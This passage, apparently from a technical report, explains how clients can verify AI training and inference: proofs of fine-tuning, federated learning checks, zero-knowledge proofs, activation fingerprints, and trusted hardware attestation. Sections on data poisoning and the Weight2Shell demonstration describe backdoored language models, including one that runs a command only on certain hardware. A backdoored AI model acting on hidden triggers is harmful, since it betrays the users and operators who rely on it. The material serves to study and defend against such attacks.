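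At that speed, proving a run of 2,048 examples, one at a time, would take about 19 days for the slowest model, and the client would need about two hours to check the proofs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that a 14-billion-weight model trained on the same number of examples in under two minutes without proofs. The hardware and training methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but a client with the weights and suitable machines could probably repeat the training faster than it could check the proofs. The advantage of the proofs is that the client can check the training while the weights and data stay secret.

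*Trusting What You Cannot See* introduces AFTUNE, a system that adds much less overhead but gives weaker evidence. It divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The provider saves the model's state at the edges of each block and sends the client hashes of it. After training, the client picks some blocks to be recomputed in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor at the provider's site. AFTUNE added 11% to 28% to the training time of the 14-billion-weight model, depending on block size, and 18% to 36% to that of an 8-billion-weight model. For the larger model, it also stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 examples.

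Suppose the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks ten at random. The chance of missing every bad block is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the client has a 65% chance of catching the provider. Sampling works well against a provider that skips work to save money. In one configuration, checking 5% of the blocks gave an 87% chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the steps. A provider planting a backdoor can tamper with far less. If it altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, a client that checked half the blocks would have only a 50% chance of catching it. A client that fears a backdoor therefore has to check nearly every block.

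Both systems verify fine-tuning but not the original model. If that model already has a backdoor, the fine-tuned model can keep it even if the fine-tuning is verified.

### Honest training on poisoned data

A verified run can also produce a backdoored model if somebody tampered with the data beforehand, which is known as data poisoning. The proof would still be valid, because the trainer did apply the agreed method to the agreed data. AFTUNE can detect a provider altering the client's records, because the client has already hashed them, but not records that were bad when the client collected them.

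In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor was harmless and made the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. These results don't show how many poisoned examples a model for mammograms or loan applications would need, but they suggest that adding more clean data is a poor defence.

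*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. Such a backdoor works only if training learns the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

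Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because there the trainer tampers with the random numbers or changes the model directly. The defender also needs full access to the model and many known triggers, which a bank that suspects nothing won't have. But after discovering a set of fraudulent applications, the bank might be able to work out the rule behind them and block the rest.

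### Training together without pooling data

Data poisoning is harder to prevent when the data belongs to several organisations that can't look at one another's records. Hospitals may want to train on more patients than any one of them has, and banks may want to spot criminals who spread payments across several banks, but both have strong reasons not to share the records. In *federated learning*, each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the model and sends it back, and the process repeats. Twenty hospitals and research centres reported in 2021 that they had used this method to train a model that predicts how much oxygen a Covid patient will need.

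The changes in the weights can still reveal something about the patients. One remedy is for the hospitals to add to their updates random numbers that cancel out in the total. If three hospitals have updates of 2, 5 and 8, and add 7, −3 and −4, the coordinator receives 9, 2 and 4, and the total is still 15. But this also stops the coordinator from noticing a suspicious update from one hospital.

*SoK*, a 2026 survey by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, compares 13 systems that let participants check one another using either zero-knowledge proofs or protected hardware. The overheads below come from different experiments and are only a rough guide.

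| What a hospital may want to check | Systems that address it, fully or partly | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator combined the updates correctly | 10 of 13 | 15 minutes to prove and 7.5 to check, per round, for a small image network |
| Another member followed the agreed training method | 6 of 13 | 6 to 22 minutes per training step for a medium-sized image network |
| Another member's update is within agreed limits | 5 of 13 | 76 seconds to prove and 0.3 to check, per member and round, for a small image network |
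| Another member used the dataset it had registered | 2 of 13 | 0.6 seconds per round for a small language model, after about four minutes of setup |
| Another member's data is genuine | None | |

Limiting the size of each update stops one member from dominating the average, and a member can prove that it kept to the limit without revealing the update. The proof doesn't show that the member did any training, because anyone can make up numbers within the limit. Only one of the 13 systems fully covers the data, the training and the averaging, and it depends on a kind of protected hardware that isn't yet on general sale.

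No system can establish that the data is genuine, because a hospital that registers mislabelled scans and trains on them honestly will pass every check. Rizzini and colleagues also point out that none of the systems fully prevents one participant from joining under many names to gain more influence. This is less of a danger among hospitals that know each other than in a project open to anyone. Hospitals that know each other can also agree to let an outside auditor compare a sample of their records with the patients' later diagnoses, which would test the data itself.

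### The same weights on different hardware

Even when a client knows exactly which weights it has, the model may behave differently on another machine. The security company CertiK demonstrated this in *Weight2Shell* (2026) by running a language model on a Mac and on an Nvidia graphics processor, using weight files with matching hashes. Both copies received the same greeting through a program that allowed the model to run commands. The copy on the Nvidia processor replied politely, while the one on the Mac opened the calculator.

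The researchers had trained the model to do this by exploiting tiny differences in how the two machines handle numbers. The demonstration doesn't show that models often behave this way by accident. But a bank that tests a delivered model on one kind of machine and runs it on another could miss such a backdoor, even though a hash confirms that the weights are the same. The bank should test the model on the hardware and software it will use.

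## Cryptographic proofs, encrypted computation and sampled checks

A client can use a hash to confirm which weights a machine holds, but not what the machine computed with them. To verify the computation, the client has to check the arithmetic, which in a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) much faster than by repeating the multiplication.

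### Freivalds' check

Suppose a client asks a server to multiply A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]], where each inner bracket is a row. Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B, so the last entry is 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8, and the whole product is [[4, 4], [10, 8]]. The server instead returns C = [[4, 4], [10, 9]], in which the last entry is wrong.

The client picks a random vector r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with Cr. If r = (1, 1), then Br = (2, 3) and A(Br) = (8, 18), but Cr = (8, 19), so the client catches the error. If r = (1, 0), both sides equal (4, 10) and the client misses the error, because the zero in r cancels the column of C that contains the error.

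The chance of missing an error depends on the set S from which the client draws the entries of r. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in column k. Once the client has picked all the other entries of r, at most one value of the k-th entry makes the errors in that row add up to zero. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in S. If S contains only 0 and 1, this bound is one half, and 20 repetitions reduce it to about one in a million. With a billion values, a single run is enough for most purposes. The bound holds for any error the server chooses without knowing r.

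The check saves work because it never multiplies A by B. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it needs three matrix-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications, while computing AB the usual way takes about 69 billion.

Language models pose a difficulty, because they write one token at a time. When a model serves a single user, each step multiplies a large matrix of weights M by one vector x, so there is no second matrix to save work on. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, point out that Freivalds' check would then require the client to multiply r by M, which costs as much as computing Mx. (Slalom gets around this by doing that multiplication in advance and keeping the result secret, as the next section explains.)

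Their own solution is to apply an error-correcting code so that the client needs to check only a few rows. The code adds the kind of redundancy that lets a scratched disc still play, and it spreads any single error over many positions. Without it, a client that checked 30 rows out of 4,096 would miss a single wrong entry more than 99% of the time. The most computationally demanding part of the encoding involves only the weights, so one party can do it once for all clients, and anyone can check it. The client computes the steps between the matrix products itself, because they take little computation.

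In tests, a laptop without a separate graphics processor generated 7 to 15 tokens a second from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights that it could not have run on its own. The server did almost no extra work. Of the strong checks now available, this one probably takes the least computation. It works only if the weights are public, so a company that sells mammogram scores from a secret model would need a different method.

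### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can convince the hospital that the committed model produced a score, without revealing the weights. The details differ between systems, but the main steps are similar:

1. The company commits to the weights. A plain hash is not enough for most systems, which treat the weights as the coefficients or values of a polynomial. The commitment lets the company later reveal the polynomial's value at one point and prove that it hasn't changed the polynomial since.
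2. The company and the hospital turn the network into arithmetic constraints, which are equations that hold only if every step was right. A matrix product is already a set of equations. For a step such as "replace negative numbers with zero", the constraints require each pair of input and output to appear in a public table.
3. The company runs the model on the image, records the intermediate values, and produces a proof that they satisfy all the constraints.
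4. The hospital checks the proof against the commitment, the image and the score.

Many systems build the proof from a procedure called *sumcheck*, which lets a client verify a very long sum without adding it up. For example, a prover might claim that the values of h(a, b) = 2a + 3b + ab, with a and b each set to 0 or 1, add up to 11. This is true, since the four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6.

The prover first sums h over b alone and sends the result, 5a + 3. The client checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11. The client then picks a random number for a, say 5, which gives 28. The prover now has to show that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = 28. It sends the formula h(5, b) = 10 + 8b, and the client checks that 10 + 18 = 28. Finally, the client picks a random value for b, say 4, gets 42 from the formula, and checks that h(5, 4) is 42.

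If the prover had claimed 12, it would have had to start with a false formula, such as 6a + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random point. At 5, it gives 33, but the correct value is 28. The prover then has to defend another false claim in the next round, and this continues until the client checks the last claim against h itself.

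Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds, although adding four numbers directly is easier than checking their sum this way. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum, and so are the combinations of entries that these systems check. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) describe in *zkComposer* how a proof works backwards through the network. A claim about the output becomes a claim about the layer before it, and the process repeats until only claims about the image and the weights remain. The hospital itself checks the claims about the image. For the claims about the weights, the company reveals one value of the committed polynomial.

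The hospital doesn't have to be online to send the "random" challenges, because the company can generate them by hashing everything in the proof so far. If the company changes an earlier message to suit a challenge, the challenge changes too. The result is a file that the hospital, a regulator or a court can check years later. The formulas the company sends would reveal combinations of the weights, so it also adds random polynomials to keep the weights secret.

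### What the proof guarantees

*Soundness* means that a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of getting the client to accept a proof of a false statement. For one recent system, Sable, the chance is about 1 in 2¹⁰³. *Zero knowledge* gives the company model privacy against the client, but it doesn't give the hospital input privacy, because the company still has to read the mammogram to run the model.

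These guarantees rest on assumptions. zkComposer's commitments use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, while Sable relies on hash functions, which have no known comparable attack. A quantum computer could not undo a check a hospital had already made, but it could make old files useless as evidence. Obtaining challenges by hashing also assumes that the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers.

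Some systems also need a trusted setup. ZKTorch (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), for example, uses public numbers computed from a secret that must then be destroyed, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. A group usually generates the numbers together, so that the secret is lost if even one member is honest.

The constraints can also be wrong. Proof systems do arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock. On a clock with 13 hours, 5 × 3 equals 2, so a careless set of constraints would accept 2 as the product. Solberg (2026) avoids this in *Sable* by proving that no number in the computation can grow large enough to wrap around. The software may contain mistakes too. Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators proved the security of their protocol, FlashProve, in the proof-checking language Lean, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

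### Current costs

The difficulty with cryptographic proofs has always been the extra computation they require from the provider. Sanjaya and colleagues tested an earlier system, from Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT*, on a server with 192 processor cores. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took 94.55 milliseconds to process 64 tokens, while producing the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long.

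Adding processor cores barely helped, because zkGPT makes a single large proof whose parts compete for the same memory. zkComposer splits the network into 12 pieces and proves them at the same time. The company commits once to the numbers passed between each piece and the next, and the proofs of both pieces use that commitment, so the company can't claim one set of numbers as an output and feed a different set into the next piece. zkComposer cut the time to 30.6 seconds, which is still over 300 times as long as the inference.

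ZKTorch gives up some speed to support many kinds of network, whereas earlier systems often handled only one. It translates 61 common types of layer into a small set of provable operations and combines the many resulting proofs into one. It is still up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. Chen and colleagues tested it on a server with 4 terabytes of memory, using image and speech networks and language models with up to 7 billion weights. The inputs to the language models were only one or two tokens long.

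Two systems from November 2026 are much faster relative to model size, and both use a single graphics processor. Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds. It is about a hundred times faster per token than zkGPT, on a model over 200 times as large, although part of the speedup comes from using a graphics processor and leaving out zero knowledge.

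Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which proves inference for Llama 4. With 400.7 billion weights, this appears to be the largest model for which anyone has reported a full proof. (Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes a framework that could support DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights, but the ability to support a model is weaker evidence than a completed proof.)

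| System | Model | What it proved | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 147.7 s | 0.33 s | Yes |
| zkComposer | GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 30.6 s | 0.27 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | About 21 s | Yes |

Llama 4 needs less computation than its size suggests, because it uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. FlashProve also works faster in batches. According to Solberg, it processes about 111 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests at once, or about nine seconds for each 1,024-token window. By default, the proof for a window covers only the one token that follows it, so proving every token of a 200-token reply separately would take about half an hour at that rate. FlashProve has an option that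 covers a whole reply, but it applies a looser test to each token.

In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of ordinary inference. Solberg gives 41 to 50 times for Sable. Needing 50 times as many graphics processors would put a provider out of business, but it wouldn't have to prove every answer. Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. That is expensive for a chat, but a lender could easily afford it for a loan decision.

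Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with integer arithmetic so that each input has only one correct answer, but this can change the model's output. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked a different next token highest than the original did at 13.7% of positions in a test text. Many of these were probably near-ties, and the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A client should still measure the integer model's accuracy, because the proof applies to that model.

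Sable and FlashProve also prove different things about a reply. Sable covers every token, the random selection of tokens, and the decision to stop. FlashProve doesn't check the random selection, and if someone cuts a reply short, the proof remains valid for the shorter reply. However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model completely.

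Proofs are more practical for the mammogram than these figures suggest, because image networks are smaller and run once per exam. zkComposer proved VGG16, an older image network, in 20.6 seconds, and checking the proof took about a millisecond. A modern mammography model would take longer because it works on much larger images. But the hospital already waits over three minutes for cmTriage's answer, and a proof an hour later would still come long before most treatment decisions.

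### Computing on data the server can't read

None of these proofs hides the image from the company. To hide it, the hospital needs a way for the company to compute on data it can't read. *Homomorphic encryption* of the kind that Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos imagined in 1978 lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. The server returns an encrypted result that only the client can read.

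*Secret sharing* does something similar with two or more servers. Suppose one value in the hospital's image is 7 and the model multiplies it by a weight of 3. The hospital splits 7 into two shares, 20 and −13, and sends one to each server. Each server multiplies its share by 3, and they return 60 and −39, which add up to 21, the right answer. In practice the shares are random numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so neither reveals anything by itself.

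Multiplying by a known weight is easy because each server can work alone. Replacing negative numbers with zero is harder. If the servers hold 7 as shares of 20 and −13 and each does this to its own share, the results are 20 and 0, which add up to 20 instead of 7. The servers have to exchange specially prepared messages for this step, and a neural network contains millions of such steps. The step is also hard with homomorphic encryption, where even multiplications are slow. Merbaum and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption can require orders of magnitude more computation than the original task.

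Neither method gives integrity by itself. If one server returns 61 instead of 60, the hospital gets 22 and can't tell that anything is wrong. A server that computes on encrypted data can substitute a model that needs less computation or, in the usual public-key schemes, encrypt a number it made up. In their comparison of techniques, Peng and colleagues list the ability to verify results as "none" for homomorphic encryption and "limited" for computation shared between several parties.

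The computing overhead has fallen considerably for one arrangement, in which a trusted graphics processor passes most of its work to untrusted ones in the same data centre. The trusted processor disguises each input x by adding a random mask x′. An untrusted processor computes M(x + x′), and the trusted one subtracts Mx′, which it can compute quickly if it generates the masks in a special way. In tests by Merbaum and colleagues, MOSAIC, a 2026 system, needed 43 milliseconds of the trusted processor's time for each token from a model with 72 billion weights, in addition to the time taken by the untrusted processors. MOSAIC doesn't verify the results, and it adds a little noise to them.

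Maverick has a private mode that works similarly and does check the results. With masks prepared in advance, it needed 19 to 27 milliseconds of the trusted processor's time per token and generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC overall. It needs a fast connection because the two sides must exchange messages for each matrix product. A large model may need hundreds of exchanges per token, so each token could take several seconds over an internet connection with a 10-millisecond delay.

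Privacy can make verification easier because a server that can't read queries can't distinguish tests from real ones. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two ways to turn an existing privacy scheme into a check on the model. One of them, when added to SIGMA (a system that computes on secret-shared data), was about 15 times faster than a leading zero-knowledge proof for a single pass through a model with 7 billion weights. The guarantees are weaker than those of a proof, but they give a client already using SIGMA for privacy some integrity as well.

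### Privacy and verification with two servers

Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) combine privacy and verification more completely in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*. In their protocol, the client sends a query to two servers, for example at two cloud companies. Neither server learns anything about the query, and the client can detect a wrong result even if both servers depart from the agreed procedure. The client checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights.

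The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, which provides no verification. The servers do no more work than they would to run the model normally. Public weights probably explain much of this efficiency, because a server can multiply a disguised input by a known weight just as it would multiply an ordinary input. A client can use Llama 2-70B with 179 megabytes of local storage, which a phone has, whereas running the model locally would take 140 gigabytes.

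All of this depends on the two servers not colluding, because the query is no longer protected if they combine what they receive. Two rival cloud companies have little reason to do this, but an intruder could break into both, and a court could order both to hand over their records. The client should also make sure that the two companies aren't renting machines from the same operator, though Dragos's work on hidden routes suggests this is not always easy to find out.

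The protocol suits a hospital that wants to use a large public model on patients' notes, but not the mammogram company, which would have to publish its weights. That company could in principle encrypt the image and also produce a zero-knowledge proof of the computation, but both steps add computation, and the proof would have to cover the slow encrypted arithmetic.

### Fingerprints of internal activations

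Many clients would accept weaker evidence for a much lower price. Statistical tests run from outside the provider use only the model's answers, but a cooperative provider can also record some of the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers. Activations differ between models even when the answers are the same.

TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, records a compressed summary of the largest activations in the model's last layer. A checker with the same weights later runs the prompt and reply through the model and compares its activations with the summary. Checking is faster than generating the reply because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together. The comparison tolerates small rounding differences, so an honest provider with different hardware should pass. Solberg describes the check as approximate and statistical,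 in contrast to a proof.

A provider could defeat TOPLOC by generating the reply with a small, cheap model and then running the finished text through the advertised model to get the right activations. The summary of those activations would match, and the provider would save money because processing existing text costs less than generating it. TOPLOC would also fail to detect a provider that ran the right model but chose its tokens dishonestly, for example by always avoiding a competitor's name.

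DiFR, also from 2025, addresses this problem. In one version, the provider and the checker agree on the random numbers used to pick each token. The checker works out which token the real model would have picked and measures how far the provider's choice is from it. If a small model wrote the reply, many of the tokens would be ones the real model was unlikely to pick. Another version compares activations. It can detect changes such as quantisation from fewer tokens, but the provider has to send more data.

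Both methods still miss changes that are smaller than the rounding differences between honest runs. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a provider can choose whichever it prefers and blame the hardware. The checker also needs the weights and a machine that can run the model. A hospital that buys scores from a secret model would therefore have to find an auditor that the model owner trusts with the weights.

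### Committing first and sampling later

A client that can't verify everything can check a random sample, provided that the provider has committed to all of its records beforehand. To commit, the provider builds a hash tree: it hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it sends to the client. The client then picks records at random. For each one, the provider sends the record and the hashes that link it to the final hash, about 30 for a billion records. Because the client already has the final hash, the provider can't change a record after learning which ones the client picked.

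A client could check a year's answers as an auditor checks records, by requiring full proofs only for a random sample that it selects. A few hundred proofs would probably expose a provider that falsified 1% of the answers. If proving a score takes 50 times as much computation as producing it, proving 2% of a year's 15,000 scores would only double the total computation. At that rate, however, a provider that falsified a single patient's score would escape detection 98% of the time.

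The same idea works inside a single computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to every activation. The client starts with one of the model's outputs and checks that it follows from the previous layer's values and the committed weights. The client then picks one of those values at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input.

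Different models often diverge noticeably only in the later layers, so many checks of isolated values chosen at random would find nothing wrong. Following a path from output to input ensures that the late layers are always checked. The provider's extra work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof.

In experiments on an image network and a language model with 7 billion weights, this check always detected when the provider used a model that behaved very differently from the agreed one. The experiments also tested several ways of forging activations to fit a false answer, and the check detected them all. But the paper doesn't prove that every forgery would fail, and its formal guarantee covers only the substitution of a substantially different model. A copy of the agreed model that had been lightly quantised or trained a little further might pass.

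Targeted tampering is a greater concern. Suppose a provider runs the right model on a mammogram, then alters one of the 1,000 values in the last layer before the output, by enough to turn a high risk into a low one. The output follows from the altered value, so the first step of the check passes. A single random path would go through the altered value one time in 1,000, and a hundred paths would find it about 10% of the time. The check therefore offers much less protection against somebody who wants to harm one patient than against a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, because a cheaper model changes values everywhere.

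The revealed activations also leak information about the model, so this version isn't zero-knowledge. Anchuri and colleagues give an alternative for clients that can hire two providers, at least one of which is honest. If the providers' answers differ, the client repeatedly asks where their computations diverge until it has only one small step to check. The client won't detect a wrong answer if both providers return it, whether by mistake or by collusion.

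### What a certificate covers

A valid proof can also mislead people who assume it proves more than it does. If a hospital wants to know whether a model is accurate, the provider can prove in zero knowledge that its secret model scored 99% on a set of test images. A commitment ties the provider to that model, so it can't pass the test with one model and use another on patients.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that proving a model's accuracy on a test set isn't enough if the provider knows the test set in advance. In their experiments, a provider could prepare its training data so that an honestly trained model passed the test but did badly on everything else. One model was more than 99% accurate on the test set and less than 30% accurate on new examples of the same kind. The proof was still valid because it covered only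 the test set. Proving that the training followed the agreed method would not have helped either, because the provider followed that method and manipulated only the data.

They examined nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy, and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Whether some of the six are vulnerable depends on how people would use them. The schemes don't fully specify where the test data comes from, but they suggest public datasets, which any provider can download. The cryptography was sound in all these cases.

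The remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training set. A hospital could keep 1,000 mammograms secret until the provider has committed to a model, then test the model on them. A model that is right 30% of the time has practically no chance of getting 990 of them right. If the provider sees the images during the test, the hospital needs new ones to test the next version. The result applies only to patients and scanners similar to those in the sample, and the test would almost certainly miss a backdoor that responds to one image in a billion.

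## Trusted hardware and attestation

A proof lets the hospital check the mammogram company's work but doesn't hide the image, and the methods that do hide it are slow or rely on two servers not colluding. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data in encrypted memory, where the machine's other software and its administrators can't read them. It can provide both integrity and privacy at close to normal speed, but the hospital has to trust the hardware.

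### How attestation works

The hospital needs evidence that a real TEE is at the other end of the connection, with the right program inside. Suppose the company has published the source code of its mammogram software, and an auditor has compiled the code and hashed the result. The check then works as follows:

1. When the processor starts the protected environment, it hashes the code and settings that it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
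2. The program inside creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the program can decrypt, because the private key never leaves the TEE.
3. The hospital sends a fresh random number.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the public key. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The hospital's software checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the auditor's hash. If anything is wrong, it sends no data.
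6. Otherwise it encrypts the mammogram with the public key and sends it. The program decrypts the image, runs the model and returns an encrypted score.

The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). The public key links the report to the connection. Without this link, the hospital could approve one machine and send the image to another (*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, 2026).

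The measurement often covers the program but not the weights, which the company wants to keep secret and loads later. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a solution in which the program hashes the weights and adds the hash to the signed report. The hospital can then compare the hash with the company's commitment, and it can trust the hash because it has already checked the program that computed it.

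### Whom the client still trusts

The hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could make an ordinary computer pass as a TEE. It also has to trust the program's author. If the author included a line that copies every image to a disk outside the TEE, the attestation would correctly show that this program was running. So someone has to read the code and confirm that it compiles to the program with the attested measurement. Few hospitals can do this, so most would have to trust an auditor as well.

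If a company supplies the software that checks the measurements and can quietly change the list of approved ones, it can approve any program it likes. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how the small company sol pbc deals with this. Its journal app can send work to a model on protected hardware in Microsoft's cloud. Each open-source release of the app includes the approved measurements, so the company can't change them without visibly sending everyone a new version.

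### Slalom

In Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh designed in 2018, a trusted execution environment (TEE) stays in control but passes the matrix multiplications to an untrusted graphics processor in the same machine. TEEs were then too slow for large neural networks, and an unprotected graphics processor was at least 50 times faster. Intel's TEE, SGX, was available only on desktop processors and had 128 megabytes of protected memory, while the image network VGG16 needed about 550.

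The remaining steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, took only about 1.5% of the computation for VGG16, so the TEE does them itself. For a layer with input x and weights W, Slalom does the following:

1. In advance, the TEE picks a random mask r and computes rW. It also picks a secret random vector s and computes Ws.
2. When an image arrives, the TEE sends x + r to the graphics processor, which returns (x + r)W.
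3. The TEE subtracts rW, which leaves the result it wanted, y = xW.
4. The TEE checks that y · s = x · (Ws).

Suppose the weight is 4, the input is 6 and the mask is 15. The TEE has already computed 15 × 4 = 60. It sends 6 + 15 = 21, gets back 21 × 4 = 84, and subtracts 60 to get 24, which is 6 × 4. In the actual protocol, the numbers wrap around, as in secret sharing, so the masked input reveals nothing about the original.

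The last step is Freivalds' check, with the slow part done in advance. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, computing the matrix product takes about 16.8 million multiplications, while the check takes 8,192. Slalom runs the check twice, so for a network with 50 layers, the chance of accepting a false result from the graphics processor is less than 1 in 22 billion.

The TEE can reuse s for later images because the graphics processor never learns it, but it must use each mask only once. If two images shared a mask, the graphics processor could subtract one message from the other and get the difference between the images. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines weaknesses in later systems that prepare their noise in advance.

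Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as the TEE did alone when it provided only integrity, and 4 to 11 times as many when it also provided privacy. The second range excludes the time spent preparing the masks. Computing rW takes the TEE about as long as running the layer, so the private version only helps a service with quiet periods for this preparation. Slalom also exposes the weights to the graphics processor, so it wouldn't stop someone at the operator from stealing the mammogram company's model. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem, partly because the weights change after every batch, which makes the prepared values useless.

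*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for language models. A TEE checks an untrusted graphics processor's results for attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. To allow for rounding, the TEE accepts errors up to twice the largest seen in honest runs, so it would also accept tampering that keeps errors within that limit.

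### Graphics processors with built-in protection

Slalom's design made sense when no graphics processor could be trusted. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, has a protected mode in which it exchanges encrypted data with a TEE on the main processor and signs its own attestation report. Newer TEEs from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so they can run ordinary software. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) notes that the protected area can now enclose the entire inference, so the TEE no longer needs masks or checks on matrix products.

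This protection slows computation only slightly. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, some of them from Phala, which sells inference, found that the H100's protected mode slowed most language-model requests by less than 7%. For large models and long inputs, the slowdown was close to zero. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4% to 8% loss of speed in 2025. Most of the delay comes from moving encrypted data between the chips. By comparison, Slalom at its best ran at less than half the speed of an unprotected graphics processor, and a zero-knowledge proof still multiplies the computation by 40 or more.

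But the protected area now contains far more software, any part of which could leak data. The client also needs to check two chips and confirm that they are working together on its request.

### Commercial services

Apple, Google and Meta run services of this kind for consumers, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Services for businesses are newer. Many companies buy access to models through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither service offered inference in a TEE, although Amazon and Google both rent out protected machines. It also found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic or OpenAI.

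Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too large for an iPhone to process. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple records the measurement of every production release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and an iPhone sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. Researchers can download the releases and run them on a Mac, though Apple has published the source code of only some components.

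Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, does a similar job for its Pixel phones using Google's own AI chips. Google paid the security company NCC Group to review the system. NCC found a way to identify some users from the timing of their messages, a flaw Google considered low-risk. NCC concluded that Google had done a lot to protect users' data from outsiders and rogue employees, but that Google as a whole could still choose to expose it.

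In 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference in which prompts stay encrypted until they reach an attested environment. The same protection can also guard the model's weights against theft, which gives the model owner its own reason to pay for the hardware.

In September 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere added optional encrypted inference to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer its own copy of a model. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the option costs nothing extra. The service uses Nvidia's protected mode with a TEE from Intel or AMD. Cohere registers the approved measurements with an Intel service, which can confirm that a machine started with the right configuration. Cohere told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner could not establish whether verification happens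 for every request or only when the machine starts.

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as an early version with no date for general release. A companion system scans for misuse. Customers receive the full alerts, while OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more. As when a provider keeps only a flag, this falls slightly short of input privacy because OpenAI still learns something about the input.

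| Service | Who can use it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Owners of recent Apple devices | The public log, the released software and part of its source code |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Users of some features on Pixel phones | Google's technical description and NCC's review |
| Anthropic's confidential inference | Nobody yet | The published design |
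| Cohere's Model Vault | Business customers | Attestation reports, for customers. Cohere plans to publish the serving software. |
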